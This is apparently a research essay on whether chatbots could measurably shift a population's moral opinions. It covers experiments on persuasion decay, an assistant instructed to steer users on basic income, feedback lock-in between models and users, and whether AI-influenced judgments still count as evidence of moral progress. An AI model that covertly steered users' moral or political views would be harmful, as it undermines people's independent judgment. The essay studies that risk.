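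Even if the effects add up fully, the population shift is large only if each effect fades slowly after the first month. If each effect kept losing 60% every month, the sum would be 0.67 instead of 3.63, and the population shift would be 0.5 points. The slow fading assumed in the table comes from combining two British studies that used different models, so the rate for the months between their measurements is a guess.

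If opinion is evenly split and the answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 2.8-point shift would move four or five people in a hundred across the midpoint.

The 12.9 points also come from chatbots that researchers had told to persuade. For ordinary use, the immediate effect multiplied by the net direction matters more than either number alone, and here that product is 2.6 points. This is not implausibly high, since GPT-4o moved people 3.7 points towards feminism without being told to persuade. But on US policy issues in general, researchers detected no movement towards a model's own position.

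### Does a second conversation add anything?

Within each experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues never gave a participant the same issue twice, so the results can't show what happens when a chatbot argues for the same position every month. They list this among the questions for future research.

The closest test is the eight-week experiment on universal basic income, in which Velez and colleagues found no build-up across weekly surveys. The effect of having the persuasive assistant was 0.099 standard deviations among the 24% of people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week, and 0.034 in the whole sample. We would expect this pattern if each mention had a brief effect and little accumulated over time.

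The pattern is only suggestive, since people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't, and Velez and colleagues warn against reading these comparisons as causal. Participants also saw only a few passing remarks about a basic income. Those whose assistant favoured it had an average of three conversations that mentioned it, and those whose assistant opposed it had an average of 1.8.

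Later conversations may have less effect, because the best arguments may come up in the first one and a person who already half agrees has less room to move. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people initially fairly opposed to its position (25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those initially fairly favourable (75th percentile). This result compares different people and measures the AI's lead over humans rather than its whole effect, but it fits the third row of the table better than the fourth.

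On the other hand, people may come to trust a chatbot they use every day. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) consider it very likely that chatbots will become more persuasive as users form attachments to them. There is little evidence for this so far. In the basic income experiment, the assistant moved people who already trusted it by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.38).

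A six-month experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign people to have one, three or six full conversations about the same moral question, a month apart, and survey each person a month after their last conversation. If each conversation only renews the effect of the one before, all three groups should have moved equally far. If the effects add up in full, the group with six conversations should have moved more than four times as far as the group with one.

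### How often moral questions come up

Chatbots reach enough people that they could affect a population's average moral judgment. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. By early 2026 ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, a number that has grown since. If all of those users were adults, they would be about 15% of the world's roughly six billion adults. More than 70% of the messages in the paper's data were unrelated to work.

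Few of these messages are clearly about morality, though. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* divides them into asking (49%), doing (40%) and expressing (11%), which includes personal reflection and play. Relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of messages. None of these categories isolates moral questions. A question about whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for less than it is worth may fall under practical guidance, so the share of messages seeking moral advice in a broad sense is probably above 1.9% and certainly below 49%.

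Newer data show how often people discuss public controversies with AI. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 touched on politics, policy or social issues. That share may be higher than usual because the midterm elections were weeks away. On Velez and colleagues' own platform, immigration accounted for 0.3% of conversations and abortion for 0.04%.

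These shares suggest that the monthly scenarios overestimate how often the average user discusses a single issue. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which would be 520 a year. At that rate, the average user would discuss immigration about three times in two years and abortion once in five years. An issue would have to make up 2.3% of conversations to come up every month, nearly eight times the share for immigration.

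Individuals vary a great deal around these averages. A woman whose father is asking for help to die may talk to a chatbot about it every night for a month, while most people never raise the subject. The people repeatedly exposed on a particular issue are therefore probably a small group with a personal reason to care about it. The 30% in the estimate is more plausible for moral questions in general than for any single question.

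That broader figure would be right if conversations about different questions all shifted the same general outlook, for example by making people give more weight to consequences. The effects of a chat about a laptop in March and one about a sick parent in April could then add up. But the experiments on rule-based and outcome-based chatbots did not establish that people's general outlook had changed, and without such a change, people would need separate exposure to AI on each issue.

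### Who asks a chatbot for moral advice?

Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 695 Americans in two studies in 2025 for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*. Participants rated how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot, from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). Those who prayed and attended services more often also sought this advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. The association held after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income and politics.

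Religious people seem to ask chatbots for moral advice more often mainly because they ask everyone more often. Zheng and colleagues also asked how often people consulted 13 other sources of moral advice, none of them AI or religious. This frequency statistically accounted for 81% of the link between religious practice and asking chatbots in the first study, and 66% in the second. Believing that chatbots have some authority on moral matters accounted for a smaller part, and believing in objective moral truth accounted for almost none.

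Part of the correlation may come from the questionnaire. People rated prayer, attendance, chatbot advice and other advice on the same seven-step frequency scale, so anyone inclined to choose high numbers would appear both more devout and more reliant on advice. When Zheng and colleagues instead measured religiousness with a plain question that had different answer options, the correlations fell to 0.21 and 0.27. Both were still clearly above zero, so the shared scale is unlikely to explain the whole correlation. The surveys can't show whether religious practice leads people to consult chatbots, or whether either changes anyone's views.

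The result matters for the population estimate because multiplying averages works only if exposed people are as easy to move as everyone else. If the people who ask chatbots for moral advice also ask many friends and relatives, the chatbot's answer is only one of many they get. Velez and colleagues expect the people who bring up politics with a chatbot to be the most politically engaged, and those people's attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. If exposed people moved only half as far as the participants in experiments, every figure in the table would halve.

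It could also work the other way. On an issue such as assisted death, a chatbot that leaned towards acceptance would reach more of the religious users who have the furthest to move, though they might not move.

The formula also measures a conversation's effect against no persuasion at all, but people who don't ask a chatbot may ask someone else. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the net effect on society depends on what the AI conversation replaces. If it replaced a conversation with a human who would have argued for the same side, the immediate difference would be 12.9 minus 7.3, or 5.6 points. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that chatbots mostly add to people's other sources of moral advice. If so, little would need to be subtracted from the effect.

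### The case for expecting little

Ben Tappin, one of Hackenburg's co-authors, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that research has concentrated on how persuasive messages are when it should have focused on how many people see them. A successful piece of online content can reach tens or hundreds of times as many people as a typical one, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as the average. The figures for chatbots fit this argument well. The AI moved people 2.7 times as far as random laypeople did, while political and social issues as a whole come up about 140 times as often with Claude as abortion did on Velez and colleagues' platform.

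Chen and colleagues tried to find out how much it costs to expose people to AI persuasion. They first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still up by about 5 after five weeks, so about 40% of the effect remained. On an index of three related questions, the effect fell from 0.36 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale, so 57% remained. A three-minute video of a teacher talking about his undocumented students worked just as well.

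They then ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If each conversation had the five-week effect from the experiment, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 supporters, or 0.04% of the adults shown it. This calculation uses the population formula, with a measured exposure rate and every conversation pushing in the same direction.

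Chen and colleagues nevertheless estimate that chatbots cost less, at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter compared with $100 for video advertisements. Their comparison favours the chatbot because they discounted only the advertisements' effect. They asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in an experiment would remain in the real world, and used the lowest answer, 1%. With the median answer, 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

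Advertising costs are a weaker objection to influence from the chatbots people already use. A campaign has to find listeners, whereas a company such as OpenAI has hundreds of millions of people asking it questions every week. But most of those questions have nothing to do with any particular moral issue, and raising the issue unprompted can put people off. In the basic income experiment, users of the persuasive assistant rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it, by 0.11 standard deviations in each case. These differences are small, and users did not use the assistant less during the study. Still, the ratings suggest that a company can't increase one term of the formula indefinitely without reducing another.

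In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, including Velez, expect that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve, even with widespread AI use. They think most people will keep consuming little political news. Their forecast is about politics, and it applies better to questions that people encounter mainly through the news than to questions that arise in their own lives. They make an exception for governments that control AI development, which may build their preferred narratives into it. Such a government could push nearly all users the same way, as in the last column of the table, although the retained share and the number of relevant conversations would still limit the result.

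### Opposite pushes may not cancel

The main estimate assumes that chatbots are equally persuasive in both directions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models on two policy issues and found substantially larger effects when the models argued for a policy than when they argued against it. If chatbots pushed half of their users towards a view by 15 points and the other half away from it by 10, the average among those users would rise by 2.5 points, almost exactly as much as in the main estimate.

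The asymmetry need not favour the same side on every issue. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot openly challenge people's views on a basic income, supporters moved 0.42 standard deviations against it, while opponents moved only 0.22 towards it. A complete estimate would therefore use a separate effect for each direction and each issue. A chatbot that always argued against its user's view could still move the average towards the side with the more effective case.

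### Views that spread, and models that learn from their users

People who change their minds may pass the new view on to friends. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that people now call on chatbots in public debates on social media, where many readers can see one reply. Suppose each one-point shift in the average causes a further k points as the view spreads. Those k points cause another k × k, and so on, so the total is the original shift divided by 1 − k. If k is 0.5, every figure in the table doubles. Raising the smallest estimate, 0.1 points, to the largest, 2.8, would take a k of about 0.96. Unless views spread almost that strongly, whether repeated conversations add up matters more than whether people pass their views on.

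Wider adoption might also make the effects last longer. Participants whose views changed in the experiments went home to friends and relatives who hadn't talked to the chatbot, and conversations with them may have caused some of the fading. If the chatbot had changed the friends' and relatives' views in the same way, those conversations would have weakened the effect less. Experiments on scattered individuals can't measure this difference, so they may underestimate how much of the shift would last in a whole population.

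In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a stronger form of feedback. Developers train models on what people write and prefer, people adopt some of what the models tell them, and the next models learn from those people. The researchers fear that this could lock a population into a false or harmful belief that is hard to change, even with later evidence.

In their mathematical model, a group of people tries to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes a new, imprecise measurement in every round. A chatbot combines everyone's current estimates and reports the result, which people treat as independent evidence even though it already contains their own earlier estimates. They therefore count the same evidence twice, the chatbot collects the result, and they count it again. The group becomes locked in when:

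(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the chatbot gives each person's estimate, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means an estimate counts as much as one's own. Each time estimates pass from the people to the chatbot and back, confidence from earlier rounds is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, this factor is 1.21, so that confidence grows by 21% per round trip. New measurements add only a fixed amount each time, so early errors soon outweigh everything learned later. With both weights at 0.09, the factor is 0.81, so confidence carried over from earlier rounds fades and the group finds the right answer.

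For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, even minute weights would pass the threshold for lock-in, but only if each additional user counts as additional evidence. If the developer instead gives all users together a fixed weight of 1, then N − 1 and λ₁ cancel out, and lock-in requires people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trust in each member tends to fall as a group grows, so the condition doesn't automatically hold for very large groups.

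The model is also hard to apply to morality because it assumes a correct answer that people can measure independently, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have one. If morality has no equivalent of the new measurements, the model gives no reason to expect a group to correct itself, however little its members trust the chatbot.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 agents, all run on the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", run on the same model, which summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, their opinions averaged about 0.5 at the start and ended up around 0.9.

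The simulation shows that a summary of people's own views can move a divided group to an extreme. It is weak evidence of whether, or how fast, this would happen with real people. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, and the agents had no jobs, families or news to give them other ideas. The same model also played every agent, so they all shared any leanings it had.

Qiu and colleagues studied real users through WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend also turned downwards at all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, as the researchers had predicted would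 happen if newer models fed users' ideas back to them.

Other things may have changed around those dates, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, variety fell after updates on all six of their measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The study also measures the concepts people mention, which can differ from the views they hold. Two people who disagree about abortion may use the same concepts to discuss it, so variety could fall without anyone changing their mind, or stay the same while everyone moved to one side. Qiu and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which a browser extension would alter chatbots' replies for randomly chosen users. To measure the feedback, researchers would also have to train a new model on what those users then wrote.

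## Would such a movement change a verdict of moral progress?

If AI moved average opinion by two points, near the top of the range estimated above, it could reverse the majority on a few moral questions and would make no visible difference on most. The judgments people cite as evidence of moral progress can come from surveys, deliberative panels or pools of raters, and a small influence could change the results of some of these more easily than others. Philosophers disagree about whether a judgment should still count as evidence if AI has influenced it.

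### How close opinion is to the midpoint

Suppose people rate a practice from 0 (always wrong) to 100 (always acceptable), and their ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 30. Half of them are above the midpoint. If the average rises to 52, the share above the midpoint rises to about 52.7%, which turns a tie into a majority. If the average had started at 40, the same two-point shift would raise that share from 36.9% to 39.5%, and most people would still be below the midpoint.

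Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports how many Americans considered each of 20 behaviours morally acceptable in May 2026. If people's answers reflect underlying ratings with a standard deviation of 30, these shifts in the average would bring acceptance to exactly 50%:

| Behaviour | Morally acceptable | Shift needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion | 49% | 0.8 points up |
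| Death penalty | 52% | 1.5 points down |
| Gambling | 57% | 5.3 points down |
| Gay or lesbian relations | 62% | 9.2 points down |
| Birth control | 83% | 29 points down |

Americans are also almost evenly split on doctor-assisted suicide and medical testing on animals. A two-point shift could therefore change the majority view on perhaps four of the 20 behaviours.

People also judge progress by the direction of a trend. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), acceptance of gay or lesbian relations peaked at 71% in 2022, then dropped to 64% within a year. A shift of 2.7 points in either direction would not reverse the rise in acceptance over two decades, but an upward shift could turn the decline since 2023, from 64% to 62%, into a small rise.

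Gallup (2026) also asks whether the country's moral values are getting better or worse. The share answering "better" was 14% in 2024, 29% in 2025 and 15% in 2026. A two-point shift would not be noticeable among swings of that size, and it could not change the overall verdict when 80% now answer "worse". The 2025 poll was the first after Donald Trump returned to office, so some people may have been judging the government more than the nation's morals.

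### Could a survey detect the shift?

Suppose researchers survey 1,500 people before the two-point shift and another 1,500 afterwards. The standard error of the difference between the two averages, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

30 × √(1/1,500 + 1/1,500) = 1.1 points

The difference has to exceed about 2.1 points to be statistically significant, so a true shift of 2 points would reach significance only about 45% of the time. Each survey would need about 3,500 people to raise that chance to 80%.

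Yes-or-no questions are less sensitive, because they don't record how far anyone is from the midpoint. Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults in May 2026, according to FOX 13 News' *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026). Comparing two polls of that size would reveal a 2.7-point change about one time in five.

Even a large enough survey could not show that AI had caused the change. Gallup links the recent decline in support for LGBTQ+ issues to a period in which conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes. Among Republicans, acceptance of gay or lesbian relations has fallen by 21 points since 2022. If chatbots had moved opinion by two points in either direction over those years, nobody could distinguish their effect from that of politics by looking at the trend. Comparing chatbot users with non-users would not solve this, since the two groups differ in many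 other ways.

### Panels and raters

A panel's verdict can change more easily than a survey's result because a panel has fewer members. If nine experts are divided five to four, the verdict reverses when one of the five changes their vote. Experts may hold firmer views than the public, but they can use the same chatbots.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), an example of a larger deliberation, used Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's statements, to gather the public's preferences about how a language model should behave. The researchers turned these preferences into a written "constitution" and trained a model to follow it. In a process like this, a small shift matters most for principles whose support is close to the level required for inclusion. Once included, a principle affects how the model answers all its users.

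AI companies also use raters to check whether their models behave well. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible replies to sensitive prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a reasoning model applying the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and OpenAI changed parts of the Model Spec in response to the disagreements.

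A two-point shift would barely affect an agreement rate of 80%, but it could affect choices between the most contested replies. If two replies divide the public evenly, each has a 50% chance of being favoured by most of a group of five raters. If 2.7% of people then switch to one side, that side's chance rises to 55%. Over thousands of such choices, a model trained on the majority answers could learn the preference, even though no single choice would look suspicious.

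The comparison is also not fully independent of AI. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doing the ranking had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. If raters have also learned some of their preferences from chatbots, people and models may agree partly because they have influenced each other.

AI can have a much larger effect when raters see its suggestions while they work. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had people label the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 vaccines and community support. Five people labelled each excerpt. Without help, 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested were chosen by at least three of the five. When people saw GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. The share chosen by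 all five rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%.

This made GPT-4 look better at the task. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.47 against the labels of unassisted people and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both comparisons. The suggestions also changed what the excerpts seemed to be about. The number labeled with the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from four to 19.

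The task was to identify themes rather than judge right and wrong, and a suggestion on the screen influences people more than a conversation last month. The experiment is still a reason not to treat agreement among raters as a sign of quality. Schroeder and colleagues point out that researchers normally take high agreement to mean that labels are reliable, but giving everyone the same suggestions raises agreement whether or not the suggestions are right.

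### Why more people don't remove a shared push

A larger sample helps when people's errors are independent. One person answers a little too high because she is in a good mood and another too low because he misread the question, and across many people these errors mostly cancel out. A push that moves everyone the same way does not. If σ is the standard deviation of individual answers, n is the number of people and b is the shared push, then:

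Average squared error = σ²/n + b²

If people's answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the typical random error in the average is 3 points for 100 people, 0.8 for 1,500 and 0.3 for 10,000. But a push of 2 points shared by everyone shifts the average by 2 points, however many people answer.

A larger panel can even make a small shift in opinion more likely to change the verdict. Suppose the public is evenly divided about a practice, and a randomly chosen panel votes on it. The panel approves the practice half the time. If chatbots then move 2.7% of the public in favour, a panel of 25 people approves it about 61% of the time, a panel of 101 about 70% and a panel of 1,001 about 95%. This is because a larger panel represents current opinion more accurately, including the part that came from the chatbots.

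A shared influence is an error only if it moves people away from a better judgment. Jurors who hear the same good evidence also shift their views together, and their verdict should be better for it. The statistics look the same whether a chatbot gives everyone the same good reason or the same bias.

### Does the view survive reflection?

One answer is that the origin of a moral view doesn't matter, provided the person still endorses it after careful thought. People change their minds because of novels, sermons and chance remarks, and they needn't give up their new views just because someone else prompted them.

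*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with LLMs, uses a related idea to look for harm. One sign is a user who returns to say that values adopted in an earlier conversation "didn't sit right" and attributes this to the AI. The criteria allow for problems that become apparent only over time. However, users who never notice the AI's influence have no reason to return and complain, so this sign would miss them.

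Reflection may also fail to expose a mistake, because a person whose values have changed uses the new values to assess the change. For example, if a chatbot persuades someone to care only about consequences, she may judge the change an improvement because it leads to better consequences. She may also ask the same chatbot to help her think it over.

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* therefore distinguishes between legitimate and illegitimate ways for values to change. One plausible difference is whether people can question, slow or reverse the change while it is happening. The paper also argues that AI should not prevent legitimate changes. If chatbots' preference for existing policies prevented such changes, a survey would show stable opinion, and AI would be part of the reason.

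### Reasons or deference

On a stricter view, a changed judgment counts as progress only if the person has weighed the reasons for it. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) prefer AI advisers that help people work out what to do, such as a "Socratic" adviser that asks questions, to advisers that tell them what to do. Part of their case comes from the philosopher Alison Hills, who argues that understanding helps people deal with new situations. A child who knows only that her teacher forbids stealing from a friend may not know what to do in a different case of theft.

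Other philosophers see a larger role for artificial moral advisers. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu imagine one that applies values the user has chosen, gathers the relevant information and warns of biases. This could improve decisions, because people often act on poor information or fail to live up to their own principles. Landes and colleagues object that it would give people little reason to question the values they started with. Users who lost access to the adviser might also be no better at moral reasoning than before.

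There is also a moral argument for deference. In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so they are sometimes obliged to defer to a moral expert. If a woman would judge a difficult case wrongly 30% of the time and her adviser only 10%, relying on her own judgment triples her risk of doing wrong. The people she might harm have good reason to want her to follow his advice.

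It is hard to know whether a chatbot is such an expert. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems qualify as authorities, partly because they have proved reliable. A medical system can demonstrate its reliability by correctly predicting which patients will recover. Moral advice has no comparable test. It is usually compared with what people think instead, so a chatbot will pass if people have already adopted its views.

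Relying on a chatbot for facts is less controversial than relying on it for moral conclusions. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, separates this from "pure" moral deference, which means adopting the moral conclusion of someone who has no special knowledge of the facts. A voter is not deferring in the pure sense if he accepts a chatbot's figures on how often doctors break the rules on assisted death, then decides for himself whether the practice is right.

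Many of the shifts in the dilemma experiments would probably fail the stricter test, because a recommendation without reasons moved people about as far as one with reasons. But Landes and colleagues note that deference and attention to reasons often go together. Someone may decide against buying an expensive bike partly because a friend explained why it was unsuitable and partly because she trusts the friend. We can't tell from a survey answer how much each contributed.

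### Why independence matters

Fileva agrees that something is wrong with pure deference, but she doubts that a lack of understanding explains it. People often rely on intuitions they can't explain, such as the intuition that the two trolley cases differ, and few philosophers object. She argues that people share responsibility for governing their community's morality, and that this commits them to using their own judgment. She concludes that there is a presumption against deference, which good reasons can outweigh.

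One of Fileva's examples applies especially well to certifying judgments. A scholar reviewing a manuscript should not simply adopt the other reviewer's verdict, even if that reviewer is the better judge, because the editor asked for two opinions and would get only one.

The same problem arises on a larger scale. Suppose 25 people each have a 70% chance of judging a moral question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all defer to an adviser who is right 90% of the time, each person does better, but the majority is right only 90% of the time. Enoch's argument could therefore be correct for each individual even though following it makes their agreement less trustworthy. The example assumes that moral questions have correct answers. It also assumes independent errors, which real people never fully have, so a real majority would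 be right less than 98% of the time.

This concern can also apply to people who weigh good reasons. If a chatbot gives a million users the same four sound arguments for assisted death and never mentions the pressure that some disabled patients might feel, they could all reason carefully and still overlook the same problem. Fileva's argument does not cover this case, because these people are using their own judgment.

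Independence also has drawbacks. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that refusing to learn about moral reasons from others can damage shared deliberation, especially when people trust themselves too much. For example, a man who won't accept that a joke was demeaning until he sees why himself may dismiss the people best placed to tell him.

These arguments support treating AI influence as a matter of degree. It can reduce the number of independent judgments that a majority represents without making anyone's judgment worthless. If 70% of people support a reform after hearing about it from the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence for the reform than if they had reached the same view through many different sources. This is true even if each person is entitled to the view.

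### Past reformers also persuaded people

Defenders of AI influence can point out that no moral reform has spread through people reflecting alone. Campaigners against slavery wrote pamphlets and gave speeches, and political leaders and canvassers have helped change views on gay and transgender people. If a judgment didn't count because someone had been persuaded of it, people could no longer cite agreement as evidence for any of these reforms.

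This is a convincing objection to ruling out AI influence altogether. A critic can reply that earlier campaigners competed with one another and argued in public, where opponents could answer. Chatbots talk to people in private, and many lean the same way. A campaigner's aims are also usually obvious, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for advice may not realise that it favours one side.

But earlier persuasion was not always diverse or open either. A church or a national broadcaster could give the same message to millions of people who had little chance to hear a reply. Chatbot users can ask for the opposing case and get it within seconds, although it is unclear how often they do. So it matters more whether people have heard serious arguments on both sides than whether a human or a machine persuaded them.

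### Tests that could separate the cases

Researchers could test whether people have understood a reason by giving them new dilemmas. For example, after a chatbot argues that a man should keep his promise to sell his uncle a laptop, participants could judge a case where keeping a promise would seriously hurt a third person. People who had understood why the first promise mattered should be able to explain whether the same reason still applies. Those who had only learned to favour promises would be more likely to say again that the promise should be kept.

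Researchers could also remove one part of the conversation at a time, as *Just the Facts* did for conspiracy beliefs. Some participants could receive a recommendation without reasons, and others the reasons without a recommendation. Researchers could later tell a randomly chosen half of each group that the chatbot had instructions to favour one side. Learning this gives people a reason to abandon a view they adopted on the chatbot's authority, but not one they adopted because its arguments were good.

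One experiment in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* comes close to this design, because some participants saw the general warning and also learned about the LLM's motives. They learned this before the conversation, so it may have changed how they listened. Revealing the motives afterwards would show more clearly what the new view was based on.

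Delayed measurement would be useful in opinion surveys too. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that using LLMs temporarily shifts people's priorities towards personal concerns. If many people in a survey had talked to a chatbot that morning, the results might reflect a shift that would be gone by the following week. Pollsters could check this by randomly assigning participants to be interviewed either a day or a month after a conversation. A change that lasts a month could still come from deference, so pollsters would need the other tests as well.

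Researchers could also show chatbot users the strongest opposing argument some time after the conversation. Almost any view may weaken a little when challenged, so they would need to show the same argument to people who had reached the view without a chatbot. If the chatbot users changed their minds much more often, they had probably adopted the view without considering the other side. If both groups changed their minds equally often, there would be less reason to discount the views that came from AI.

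None of these tests measures how much everyday chatbot use has changed a population's moral views. To measure this, researchers could randomly encourage some people to use chatbots less and compare their moral views with everyone else's months later. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik encouraged more use instead. They asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation with an AI every day for 28 days, while a control group continued as usual. Encouragement substantially increased this kind of use, so it can change people's habits.

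*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that people in the experiment's AI group spent less time with friends and family in person. If their moral views had also changed, the cause could have been either what the AI told them or what they no longer heard from other people. The second would still be an effect of using AI, but not of the chatbot's arguments.

An experiment on moral views would also have to be very large. If encouragement led 30% of people to stop using chatbots, and stopping changed their average answer by 2 points, the average answers of the encouraged group and the control group would differ by 0.6 points. If answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They would need about 14,000 in each group if they adjusted for people's initial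 answers and these had a correlation of 0.8 with later answers. The French experiment had 12,365 people in total.

Even then, the experiment would underestimate AI's effect on society if people who stopped using chatbots picked up AI-influenced views from friends who still used them. Researchers could measure more of that effect by encouraging whole towns to cut back, but they would need many towns, because people in the same town influence one another.
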